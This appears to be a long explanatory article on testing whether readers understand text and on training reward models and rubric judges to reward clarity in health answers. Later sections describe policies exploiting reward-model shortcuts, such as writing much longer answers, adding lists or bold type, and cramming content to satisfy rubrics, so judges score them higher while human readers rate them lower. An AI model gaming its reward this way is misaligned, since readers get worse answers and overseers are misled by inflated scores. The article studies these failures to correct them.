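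In a recall test, readers write down everything they remember, without hints from answer options. The results are hard to score. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, counted how many words a reader's account shared with the text, which can give a correct paraphrase a low score. Leroy, Kauchak and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor*, used both automatic measures and a health educator to score recall. Counting remembered facts also leaves out mistakes. In *Beyond Readability*, a more coherent version of a text about a clinical trial raised median recall from 9.0 to 10.5 statements, but readers made errors at the same rate with both versions.

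Reading time is easy to record, but a reader may finish quickly because the text is clear or because she gave up. In the study by Säuberli and colleagues, readers with intellectual disabilities averaged 203 words a minute, compared with 168 for the other group. Some had recorded speeds of thousands of words a minute. As a group, they got through the unsimplified originals fastest, most likely by skipping them, so ranking the versions by speed alone would have put the hardest one first. These readers knew, or soon learned, that they would see the text again with the questions, so they had little reason to read it carefully the first time.

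Giving readers a task comes closest to measuring what a developer cares about. A tester can put boxes of ibuprofen and paracetamol in front of the patient and ask what she would do about a sore back tonight. For explanations of how an AI system makes decisions, the tester can ask readers to predict the system's output on new inputs, which *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) calls forward simulation. But a patient may avoid the ibuprofen because it has always upset her stomach rather than because she understood the text, and if she takes it, the tester doesn't learn which sentence misled her. Tasks are also slow to run. Questions phrased as decisions are a reasonable compromise, for example "It is Saturday night and your stools have turned black. What do you do?"

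### Where opinion and understanding came apart

In *User Evaluation of the Effects of a Text Simplification Algorithm*, Leroy, Endicott and colleagues (2013) measured the perceived difficulty of health texts separately from their actual difficulty. They noted that nobody had convincingly shown that editing to a readability formula reduces difficulty. The 2022 study also measured both kinds of difficulty. A health educator used an editing program to simplify four texts. Members of a community health centre rated the difficulty of the originals and the new versions, answered multiple-choice questions and wrote down what they remembered.

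Guo and colleagues applied the same distinction to summaries written by a language model. They took 50 abstracts of biomedical papers, each with a plain-language summary written by a person, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each abstract under different instructions. On Mechanical Turk, 150 people without medical training read summaries without knowing who wrote them. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 and could look back at it while answering three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and results.

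Readability formulas favoured GPT-4's summaries over the human ones, but readers rated the two about equally for simplicity and coherence. Readers of the human summaries did significantly better on the questions, though recall did not differ significantly. The six instructions made little difference to the ratings, and the summaries GPT-4 wrote when told to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

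Simplicity ratings in this study were related to accuracy, but only weakly. Among the responses that passed checks on attention and timing, a rating one standard deviation higher went with accuracy about 3.7 percentage points higher. A developer who had only the ratings would have concluded that GPT-4 wrote as well as people. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* tested a later model and relied on assessors' opinions. The assessors found the model's summaries more readable than the human ones and judged two-thirds of them fit to accompany the reviews, compared with a third of the human ones. The newer model may well have written better summaries, but opinions alone can't establish that readers understood them.

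Wrong answers don't always mean that the wording was unclear, because the text may have left the fact out. Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, separated these cases by adding an option for questions that the passage doesn't support. They recruited 112 native English speakers, who answered 180 questions on passages from newspaper articles. Each person saw passages in one of eleven versions: the original, a human simplification or the output of one of nine automatic systems. Six of the eleven appear here:

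| Version | Average words | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 137 | 10.5 | 78.3% |
| Human simplification | 118 | 7.4 | 77.2% |
| MUSS, trained on paired texts | 127 | 7.0 | 76.1% |
| ChatGPT | 123 | 10.5 | 74.4% |
| EditCL, aimed at grade 5 | 131 | 6.1 | 69.4% |
| Keep it Simple | 74 | 9.1 | 20.5% |

Each question was answered once per version, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. The human simplification did not help, but these readers were fluent and had little trouble with the originals. Even so, readers answered fewer questions correctly with the version that had the lowest grade level in the table than with ChatGPT's version, which had the same grade level as the original.

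The most instructive case for anyone planning to reward clarity is Keep it Simple, which used reinforcement learning to train a small model, GPT-2, to produce text that was simple, fluent and faithful to the source, with automatic scores for each. Its outputs were about half as long as the originals, and readers in Agrawal and Carpuat's comprehension test marked about 64% of the questions as unanswerable. A current model would probably not fail so badly, but the test revealed the failure without anyone predicting what form it would take. Agrawal and Carpuat didn't ask readers for opinions, so their study can't show whether these readers would have liked the short versions.

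Säuberli and colleagues had people read each text in one of three versions: the original, a simplification by trained experts or a simplification by a language model. The readers then rated the text's difficulty and answered questions about it. Readers with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly and did best with the experts' versions, but they rated those versions almost as difficult as the originals. If anything, they rated the automatic versions as easier than the originals, although they understood the automatic versions only slightly better. The automatic versions looked like the simplified German these readers were used to, which may have helped. Readers without disabilities rated the automatic versions about as difficult as the originals and probably understood them slightly less well.

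How much easier people find one version is also a poor guide to how much better they understand it. *Parallel Corpus Analysis of Text and Audio Comprehension* compared the same health information as text and as a recording. For material from WebMD, people rated the two about equally difficult, yet answered 75% of questions correctly after the text and 55% after the audio. For lay summaries from the *BMJ*, they rated the text clearly easier, but answered 72% correctly after the text and 69% after the audio. Switching between text and audio is a bigger change than rewording, so the gaps between two written answers may be smaller.

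*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, found that readers' opinion of a text and their understanding of it rose together on average, but not for each individual reader. Fifty people without medical training each read six health summaries. Experts had written the first three. For the other three, the reader put questions to a chatbot based on GPT-5.2, which then wrote a summary for that reader. Average comprehension scores were 9.03 with the experts' summaries and 9.83 with the chatbot's, and readers also rated the chatbot's summaries higher on all nine qualities. The wording may not explain these improvements, because the chatbot's summaries always came second and readers had already discussed the subject with the chatbot before reading them.

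Readers who gave high ratings, however, didn't score higher on comprehension. No correlation between the two was above 0.08 in size. With only 50 readers, the study could have missed a true correlation of about 0.3, but not a strong one. This is limited evidence against preference data, because readers may use a rating scale differently from each other, as the LAMP writers did, and still pick the better explanation when they see two side by side. Guo, Säuberli and Chan all collected ratings of single texts, so their results don't show how often readers choosing between two texts pick the one that people understand better.

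### Contracts in plain English

Legal writing provides the best evidence that readers can prefer the text they also understand better. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) compared contracts with nine other kinds of English. According to the abstract that beSpacific reposted, contracts were unusually full of rare jargon and clauses placed in the middle of other clauses, as in "the tenant, if the landlord, having inspected the flat, so requests, shall leave". In two experiments with 184 people, readers remembered and understood less of excerpts written this way.

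In a second study, published in 2023, the same researchers tested 105 US attorneys, who read legalese every day and have a professional reason to defend it. The attorneys read contract excerpts in legalese and in plain English. Gizmodo reports that they scored over 50% when recalling the plain versions and 45% when recalling legalese, on which other people scored 38%. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* reports that they also understood the plain versions better. A different group of attorneys judged the plain contracts to be better written, more likely to get a client's signature and no less enforceable. Gibson told MIT that lawyers "overwhelmingly always wanted plain English", however the researchers asked.

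Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, written by a specialist in contract drafting, calls the second study's design flawed and its conclusions misleading. Even if the result is sound, it only describes averages. The attorneys who preferred the plain contracts were not the ones who took the comprehension test, so the study can't show whether a person's preference predicted their understanding. The two versions also differed greatly. A developer could probably trust preference alone when comparing a contract in legalese with its plain translation, but two answers from a modern language model are usually much closer, and small differences in polish could then decide the choice.

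### Why clear text can mislead its readers

*From complexity to clarity* describes research on processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. People tend to rely on their feelings when they read, and they prefer simple wording partly because it feels better. This feeling is often a good guide to clarity, since tangled sentences are both unpleasant and hard to understand. But a smooth sentence that omits a condition feels just as good as one that includes it, and a reader who has never seen the condition can't tell that it is missing.

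People also overestimate what they know until they have to use it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in which people thought they knew how bicycles and zippers work, then lost confidence when they had to explain the mechanism in detail. It also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people read explanations of an AI system's decisions and felt they understood the system, but were poor at predicting what it would do in new cases.

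Explanations can raise trust along with the feeling of understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added AI-written explanations to charts about AI systems' decisions, and ratings from 128 people rose by 0.35 points for understanding and 0.26 for trust. Without a test of how well these people could use the charts, a developer can't tell whether the extra trust was deserved.

None of these studies measures how far readers overrate a smooth version of an explanation compared with a rough version of the same one, so the evidence against fluent text in particular is still indirect. Knowing the subject may not protect readers either. In Guo and colleagues' study, only 21% of responses from self-described experts had more than two of the three questions right, compared with 53% from people new to the topic. The self-described experts tended to spend less time on the task, and some may not have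 been experts.

Rozenblit and Keil's method suggests a way to improve preference collection. Before choosing between two answers, a judge could write one sentence about what the patient should do. A judge who reads an answer and can't write that sentence may rate the answer's clarity more realistically. This would add perhaps half a minute per pair, and a developer should try it on a small batch first.

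### Checking a sample of preference pairs

Training directly on comprehension would avoid the problem but cost far more. In the earlier budget, the judges' choices on 6,000 pairs cost $8,700. Testing all 4,000 answers in those pairs on 20 readers each, at three minutes per reading and $18 an hour, would cost $72,000. A developer can instead test a sample and use the results to decide whether to trust the judges' choices on the rest. The numbers in the following example are invented.

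The developer picks 100 of the 1,000 health questions and one content-matched pair of answers for each, and notes which answer most judges preferred. Each pair has three comprehension questions based on the pharmacist's list of facts, including one about any warning. The developer replaces any questions that everybody gets right in a short trial. Then 400 patients who took no part in the judging each read ten answers, never two from the same pair, because the first would teach them the content of the second. Each answer gets 20 readers, and the whole test costs $3,600.

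Suppose the preferred answer has the higher comprehension score in 66 of the 100 pairs, counting a tie as half. This understates how often the preferred answer is the easier one to understand, because with 20 readers per answer, the harder answer will sometimes score higher by chance. To estimate how often this happens, the developer splits each answer's readers at random into two groups of ten and finds that the same answer scores higher in both groups in 65% of pairs. By the earlier formula for agreement between two judges, ten readers per answer correctly identify the easier answer about 77% of the time. With all 20, this rises to about 85%.

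The earlier correction for imperfect labels, rearranged, gives the true rate a from the measured rate m and the readers' accuracy p:

a = (m + p − 1) / (2p − 1) = (0.66 + 0.85 − 1) / (2 × 0.85 − 1) ≈ 0.73

So the preferred answer is really the better understood one in about 73% of pairs. With only 100 pairs, the uncertainty in m alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%.

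The rate doesn't reflect the size of the differences. If preferred answers scored 6 points higher in 73 pairs and 20 points lower in the other 27, following preference would lower the average score by about one point. The developer should also calculate the average difference between preferred and rejected answers, which needs no correction because chance errors in the two directions cancel out on average. The developer should calculate scores on the questions about warnings separately, since understanding better how warfarin works wouldn't make up for knowing less about when to get help.

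The developer should decide what rate is good enough before seeing the results, by weighing the consequences. For health advice, it might be sensible to train on preference alone only if the lower end of the range is above 70%, the average difference is positive and preferred answers do no worse on warnings. For questions like why ice floats, 60% might be enough. The developer shouldn't accept a lower rate just because a single judge's labels are also often wrong, since many patients may share a preference for answers that leave out a condition.

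The invented sample fails the rule for health advice because the lower end of its range is 60%. Testing 400 pairs would cost $14,400 and, if the measured rate stayed the same, narrow the range to about 66% to 80%, which would still fail. Reading the 34 pairs where the preferred answer scored lower is more useful. If many of those answers had moved "unless your doctor has told you to" into a separate sentence, the developer can warn judges about that fault in their instructions, collect new choices and test a new sample. If the answers share no common fault, the developer can pay for comprehension tests on the health questions where a mistake would be dangerous, use the scores to label those pairs, and label the others by preference.

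## Training the reward model

After labelling most pairs of answers by preference and the dangerous ones by comprehension, the developer can train the reward model on them. The reward model can give each answer one score, learned from judges' choices, or several scores, learned from ratings. The developer can also have a language model grade answers against a rubric.

### One score from preference pairs

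A reward model usually takes a prompt, an answer and, if there is one, a description of the reader, and outputs a single number. Training fits this number to the judges' choices using the Bradley-Terry loss.

A real reward model works out for itself which features of a text matter. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose a toy version can only count two things in an answer to the patient who takes warfarin: technical terms that the patient wouldn't know, and pronouns that could refer to either drug. A patient has judged three pairs:

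| Chosen | Rejected | Unknown terms (chosen, rejected) | Unclear pronouns (chosen, rejected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin. | Do not take it while you are on that. | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Ibuprofen can make your stomach bleed, and warfarin makes your blood slower to clot. | Ibuprofen can cause GI haemorrhage, and warfarin inhibits coagulation. | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
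| Stop taking ibuprofen if you haemorrhage. | Stop taking it if you bleed heavily. | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The score is a × terms + b × pronouns, and a and b start at zero. Every answer then scores 0, the model gives each choice a probability of 50%, and the average loss is 0.69. A training step takes the chosen count minus the rejected count for each pair, multiplies it by how far the predicted probability fell short of 1, adds up the pairs and multiplies by a small learning rate, here 0.2:

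a = 0.2 × 0.5 × (0 − 3 + 1) = −0.2

b = 0.2 × 0.5 × (−2 + 0 − 1) = −0.3

An unknown term now lowers the score by 0.2 points and an unclear pronoun by 0.3, and the average loss falls to 0.51. The model assigns a probability of 65% to each of the first two choices but only 52% to the third, so the third pair has more influence on the next step, which moves a to −0.32 and b to −0.54.

The model can now score answers that nobody has judged. "Avoid NSAIDs with warfarin, because it can cause bleeding" has one fault of each kind and scores −0.86. "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin, because together they can cause serious bleeding" has neither fault and scores 0, so the model predicts that the patient would choose the second answer 70% of the time.

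The third pair is the only one that compares one fault with the other. Without it, the first step would have given unknown terms a larger penalty than unclear pronouns, because the rejected answer in the second pair contained three unknown terms. Pairs in which each answer has a different fault are therefore especially useful. The toy model would also keep raising both penalties for as long as training continued, because the three choices never conflict. Real judges contradict one another, which limits the penalties, and developers usually stop training after one or two passes through the data.

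The writing-quality models in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* learn from writers' edits. Ren and colleagues labelled their training pairs without human annotators by counting the answer to a full writing prompt as better than one written with some requirements removed. Their 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked new sets of answers with a correlation of 94.6 out of 100 with the expected order, about one point below human annotators. A general-purpose reward model of similar size reached 82.5, and a model judge ten times larger reached 93.6.

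However, the training pairs and the test were made the same way, so the result shows that the model can spot missing requirements, not that it can recognise clear writing. When Ren and colleagues trained five policies on its scores, four of them scored higher for clarity on a benchmark, with Qwen2.5-7B rising from 80.6 to 82.9. The largest policy's clarity score fell from 92.1 to 90.6, while its score for breadth and depth rose from 70.0 to 76.3. A policy can meet more of a prompt's requirements by saying more, which doesn't always make the answer clearer.

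### Several scores from ratings

The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 gives an answer five scores, one for each attribute that the annotators rated. The language model processes the prompt and the answer, and at the answer's last token it produces a long list of numbers that represents both. A linear layer, which is a set of weighted sums, turns that list into the five scores. Training minimises the squared difference between each score and the human rating. If raters gave an answer 4 for coherence and the model predicted 3.2, the squared error is 0.64.

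Wang and colleagues argue that separate outputs stop the model from treating wordiness as quality. Longer answers are more helpful on average, so a model trained only on which answer won may learn to reward length. Two answers about warfarin might be equally long, one because it explains what an INR is and the other because it repeats the warning. Raters might give both a 3 for verbosity, but give the first a 4 for helpfulness and the second a 2. The model can't predict all four scores correctly if it treats length as helpfulness. A developer can then leave the verbosity score out of the reward, as Wang and colleagues did. Their reward was 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

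This works only if the raters rated each quality separately. If they had rated long answers as more helpful regardless of content, the helpfulness output would have learned to favour length too. The HelpSteer2 raters mostly avoided this, since their verbosity and helpfulness ratings were almost uncorrelated.

The model scored the better answer higher in 88.8% of cases on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test pairs, with Llama 3 70B as its base. With a 340-billion-parameter base it reached 92.0%, the best result on the benchmark's main sections in June 2024. Wang and colleagues attribute these results partly to the detailed ratings, but they changed the data as well as the method. When they trained the same Llama model on the original HelpSteer ratings, it reached only 66.1%, less than the 73.9% it reached with HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset. HelpSteer2's more careful ratings and more varied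 answers probably explain much of the improvement over HelpSteer.

Training with squared error on HelpSteer2 also favours helpfulness over clarity, because coherence scores vary much less than helpfulness scores. A model that predicted the average score for every answer would have a squared error of about 0.42 for coherence, compared with 1.61 for helpfulness. Predicting helpfulness perfectly would therefore reduce the error nearly four times as much as predicting coherence perfectly. Dividing each set of ratings by its standard deviation before training would correct this imbalance, but it would also magnify the noise in the coherence ratings.

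A clear advantage of ratings over choices is that a model fitted to ratings uses the same scale for all prompts, whereas Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. A developer could use the ratings model to find out, for example, that the policy explains painkillers clearly but heart drugs badly.

This design doesn't need a huge model or dataset. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, started from 1,920 pieces of feedback on short stories. People had rated whether each piece identified the story's biggest problem, was specific to that story and would improve it. Stahl and colleagues trained a separate small model for each question. The models' scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.54 for the biggest problem, 0.87 for specificity and 0.65 for improvement. On new human ratings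 of how constructive the feedback was overall, the correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for a panel of model judges. The lead is modest and neither correlation is high, but the small models take far less compute to run.

A developer can also train a model with separate outputs without using ratings. Judges could answer "Which is clearer?" and "Which is warmer?" about the same pair, and a model with two outputs could learn each from its own Bradley-Terry loss. People find these choices easier to make than ratings, but this method loses the common scale that ratings provide.

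### A model judge with a rubric

A model judge takes the prompt, the answer and a rubric, writes out its reasoning and then gives a score. An off-the-shelf judge needs no training. The developer writes the criteria, such as the earlier one about having to reread to find out which drug "it" means. Scale AI reports that a policy trained with rubrics scored 0.319 on HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, compared with 0.249 when the reward was a plain rating. These are the company's own figures, and they cover medical answers as a whole, not clarity specifically.

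Moonshot AI published a rubric of this kind for Kimi K2, a large open model from 2025. During reinforcement learning, Kimi K2 compared pairs of its own answers against several criteria. One criterion, clarity and relevance, favours succinct answers that still do everything the user wanted, preferably in brief paragraphs or compact lists. This criterion mixes clarity with brevity and layout, so an answer that explains what an INR is could lose to one that doesn't.

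A developer can also train a judge to follow rubrics more faithfully. In *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) did this with SciRM, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its input includes the criterion, the scale and an example evaluation for each possible score, so a user can change the criterion without retraining the model. They trained SciRM with reinforcement learning, giving it 1.5 points for the correct score and 0.5 for a wrong score on the scale, minus a penalty for very short or very long outputs. Every wrong score on the scale earns the same 0.5 points, so if a text deserves a 5 on a five-point scale, SciRM gets the same reward for giving it a 1 as for giving it a 4.

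SciRM judged peer reviews correctly 71% of the time on questions such as whether a comment gives the paper's authors something to act on. The same model scored 49% before training, and GPT-5.2 scored 59%. On related-work sections, which place a paper among earlier research, SciRM and GPT-5.2 both scored 83%. SciRM also did fairly well on a task it wasn't trained on, judging whether a revised paragraph followed an instruction and improved the text. It scored 78%, compared with 80% for GPT-5.2 and 84% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

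Şahinuç and colleagues added a second stage of training that rewards the model most for correcting a wrong first verdict. On another new task, deciding whether two assessments agree about a paper's novelty, this raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. But the assessments agreed in 56 of the 76 test pairs, so always answering "they agree" would also have scored 74%. The second stage made little difference on the other tasks, so the evidence that it helps is weak.

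None of these tasks measures clarity. The task called coherence tests whether a sentence about a cited paper matches what that paper found, which is closer to accuracy. SciRM is still useful evidence that a small model can learn to apply a criterion it is given, if there are enough correct scores to train it on.

### RL-XAR: tuning the rubric to favour experts

Model judges tend to prefer text written by models, which matters a great deal when their scores become the reward. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion from published computer-science papers, one section at a time. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote replacements of about the same length, and both models then judged whether the original or the replacement was better, seeing each pair in both orders. They preferred the replacement in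 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

Rubrics made this problem worse. When GPT-5.6 designed the instructions for writing each paper's rubric, the model's replacement scored higher than the human original every time. Li and colleagues found that untuned rubrics tended to list the claims, methods and results that a section should cover. A model scores well on these rubrics by cramming the whole paper into the introduction, while human authors lose points for details they left out on purpose.

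Their remedy, reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR), assumes that the expert's section is better and changes the rubrics until the judge's scores agree. It tunes the instruction that tells a model how to write a rubric for each paper. Each round has three steps:

1. A model follows the current instruction and writes about five weighted criteria for the missing section, having seen only the rest of the paper.
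2. A judge scores the expert's section and a model's section from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A program takes the weighted average and lowers it if the section is much longer or shorter than the original.
3. Another model sees the average gap between expert and model, along with the judge's brief reasons for each score, starting with the worst cases. It then rewrites the instruction to widen the gap.

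The tuning used only 13 papers, eight for the rewriting and five to check the result. On those five, the experts' sections initially averaged 3.4 out of 10 and the model's 7.6. After several rewrites, the model's sections averaged 2.7, but the experts' still averaged only 5.0. Most of the change came from lower scores for the model's sections.

The best of these instructions gives the most weight, 35% to 40%, to whether a section covers only what belongs in it, and 15% to 20% to conciseness. Some of its rules are odd. For example, it treats any mention of the authors' own method in a related-work section as a critical failure, but the related-work section on RL-XAR in the same paper repeatedly explains how RL-XAR differs from earlier work. A rule can separate a few expert sections from a model's imitations even if following it doesn't make writing better.

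Li and colleagues then used the tuned rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on about 2,240 sections from 561 papers, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. They tuned a second set of rubrics against the trained model, trained it again, and tuned a third set for testing only. In the table below, GPT-5.6 judged the sections, and scores are scaled so that the experts' sections get 10.

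| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The paper ranks writers by their lowest score, which puts the trained model first with 9.6, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. One round of training raised the smaller model's score on the rubrics it was trained on, left its score on the third set unchanged and cut its score on the second from 10.4 to 7.0. The second round mostly reversed that drop. The second rubrics also scored eight of the ten models tested above the experts, so they had become good at detecting one model's new faults but bad at recognising expert writing. The third set is the fairest measure of progress because the model never trained on it,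 and the model's score there rose from 8.4 to 9.6.

Results for other kinds of writing varied. After one round of training on story continuations, the model's score on the story rubrics rose from 2.8 to 8.2, the highest of any model tested. On Wikipedia sections, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues suspect that the judge used in training was too weak for that task.

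The sentences in the stories also grew longer, which the rubrics did not penalise. The average rose from 13.4 words to 27.1, compared with 17.1 in the human originals. Li and colleagues tried multiplying the rubric score by a factor that falls as a story moves away from the human original. A short program computes this factor from 12 measurable features, including sentence length, paragraph count and semicolons. It brought the average sentence back to 19.7 words and left the rubric score at 8.2. A check like this would also be useful in training for clarity, since readers of a medicine leaflet would notice if its sentences doubled in length.

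Very few human judgements support all this. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report on the work, counts 38, including 18 by the researchers on sections of their own papers, and the paper confirms the total. In blind comparisons, people preferred the trained model to the same model before training by 16 to 2 for paper sections and by 19 to 1 for stories. Novaknown attributes the story comparisons to "blind readers", but the paper describes them as a study by the authors, so all 38 judgements may come from the team.

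Margins this wide are very unlikely to be luck, so the training probably did improve the writing in the team's judgement. But the researchers knew which faults their rubrics penalised and may have looked for the same ones. The paper also reports no human comparison of the trained model with the experts' text, Claude or GPT-5.6, so the only support for the claim that it writes nearly as well as experts comes from the rubrics. According to Novaknown, the Meta researcher Jason Weston announced that the team had "solved the AI slop problem", which is far more than 38 judgements can support.

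The tuning loop could be more useful for clarity if its data came from the intended readers rather than from experts. Expert text is a poor model for a patient leaflet if the experts write for one another. A developer who already has patients' choices between answers could tune the rubric until the judge scores the chosen answers above the rejected ones, then check it on held-out pairs.

### Choosing by budget and audience

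A developer with little money should probably start with a model judge and a good rubric, and spend the money on testing the judge. At 45 cents a judgement, as in the earlier budget, having five patients judge each of 500 content-matched pairs costs about $1,100. If the judge picks the patients' choice nearly as often as the ceiling on measured accuracy allows, the developer may not need to train a reward model. Adapting the rubric for pharmacists takes an afternoon, but the developer then needs new test pairs judged by pharmacists, because a judge that predicts patients' choices well may predict other readers' choices poorly.

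The judge has to be a strong model, so running it takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues gave several judges the same tuned rubrics for scoring stories. The weakest judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored a model's stories higher on average than the human-written ones, while the stronger judges scored the human-written stories higher. Policy training can require hundreds of thousands of scores, and a judge writes out its reasoning for each one, whereas a trained reward model only has to process the answer once.

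A reward model that learns a single score from readers' choices between two texts suits a developer who can afford several thousand pairs and whose readers know what they find clear but can't easily turn it into a rubric. It is also the best option when readers would struggle with a rating scale. One such model can serve several audiences if each prompt describes the reader.

Separate scores are worth the extra labelling when the developer needs to know why an answer did badly, or wants to compare clarity across subjects. The raters need a scale on which good answers don't all get top marks, and enough practice to use it the same way as each other. Separate scores therefore suit a small, trained group, such as pharmacists or professional editors, better than many patients who each judge a few answers.

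## Finding what else the reward model has learned to reward

A reward model can predict readers' choices fairly well for the wrong reasons. As in the HelpSteer2 example, it may learn to reward length, because length often accompanies a good explanation and is much easier to detect.

Suppose the answer patients found clearer is also the longer one in 60% of training pairs. A reward model that judged only by length would score the longer answer 0.41 points higher, the same gap as for the mixed pool of patients and pharmacists. A policy trained with that reward model would write the longer answer almost every time, even if the extra text only repeated the warning.

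A shortcut is a feature that gets a high score because it correlated with preference in the data. Some are easy to mistake for clarity. A long answer can look thorough, a list can look organised, jargon can sound precise, and a vague sentence is often easy to read.

### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) showed how a slight preference for longer answers in the training data can become a strong one in a reward model's scores. In WebGPT, a set of human choices between answers to general questions, people chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. When a reward model trained on these choices scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72. For most training pairs, the model gave both answers nearly the same score. Where the scores differed clearly, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when people had chosen the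 shorter one.

Reinforcement learning on this reward model raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. The researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. The average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so about 98% of the gain came from writing longer answers. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes supplied the preferences, a little under half of the gain came from length.

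They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the WebGPT reward model. The judges were language models, which may themselves favour longer answers. The experiments used small models from 2023, and the WebGPT reward model was right on only 61.5% of pairs, so the effect may be smaller with a better reward model. The comparison within length bands is still worth copying.

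### Lists, bold type and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested whether models favour formatted answers. For each format, they collected 200 answers that used it, removed the format from a copy of each, and had several models choose between the two versions. A model that ignores the format would choose the formatted version half the time.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji |
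| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

Two models can have opposite biases. GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured emojis, while FsfairX usually marked them down. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several other biases. That training weakened the preference for bold type but strengthened the preference for lists.

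A few training pairs are enough to bias a reward model toward lists. Zhang and colleagues first trained a reward model on data without any lists, and it chose the list version 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the two versions differed only by a list, and the list version was always marked as better. The figure rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%, which would be 42 pairs in the earlier budget of 6,000. Content-matched pairs are especially likely to create such a bias, because differences in content can't account for the choice. If the writer of the plain versions likes bullet points, the reward model may learn to reward them.

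Policy training strengthened the bias further, particularly when the policy kept writing new answers for the reward model to score. One round of this method on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bold type and as many lists as training on a fixed batch from 60,000 prompts.

### Jargon and vagueness

Readers might prefer bold type too, so a model that chooses it 90% of the time isn't necessarily wrong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared reward models with people. GPT-4o rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or jargon, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models, all trained on a public collection called Skywork, scored the same kinds of pairs.

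The reward models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, whereas people chose it in 20.9%. This suggests the reward models were more indifferent to jargon than drawn to it. That is still a serious fault in a reward for clarity, because a policy would lose almost no reward by writing "hemodynamic homeostasis" instead of "healthy blood pressure". The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the jargon pairs, compared with about 49% expected from two judges choosing independently at those rates.

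The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer had won 54.4% of the time. The answers with jargon may also have been better informed. When Bharadwaj and colleagues varied only the jargon, people mostly preferred the answer without it.

Vague answers mention many aspects of a subject without saying much about any. The reward models chose these about 61% of the time, and again disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. The human judges here were three of the paper's authors, because the questions were about language-processing research. They knew the study's aim, so the result is weaker evidence of what other readers prefer.

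Vagueness is a particular danger for clarity labels. "Taking these together may affect your health" is easy to read, and a judge who ignores the missing advice might choose it. The earlier instruction guards against this because judges must pick the answer the patient could understand "well enough to act on".

For length, the reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and people chose it 33.7%. This comparison is less certain. The paper's agreement figures imply that all three judges made the same choice in only about 16% of the length pairs it counted, compared with 32% for jargon, so some of the disagreement between people and the reward models is probably noise. The rewriting may also have changed more than length. In the paper's example, the longer version adds that exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol, a stress hormone.

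### A policy that pleased the judge and annoyed the readers

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) saw what such shortcuts can do to a finished policy. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model with different rewards. One reward was a general reward model trained on Skywork preferences. Another was PrefBERT, a much smaller model that compares an answer with a reference answer and predicts a quality rating. GPT-4 and human annotators then scored the trained models' answers from 1 to 5 on the same criteria, including clarity and conciseness.

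| Policy | GPT-4's score | Human score | Average words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| Trained on the general reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Trained on PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

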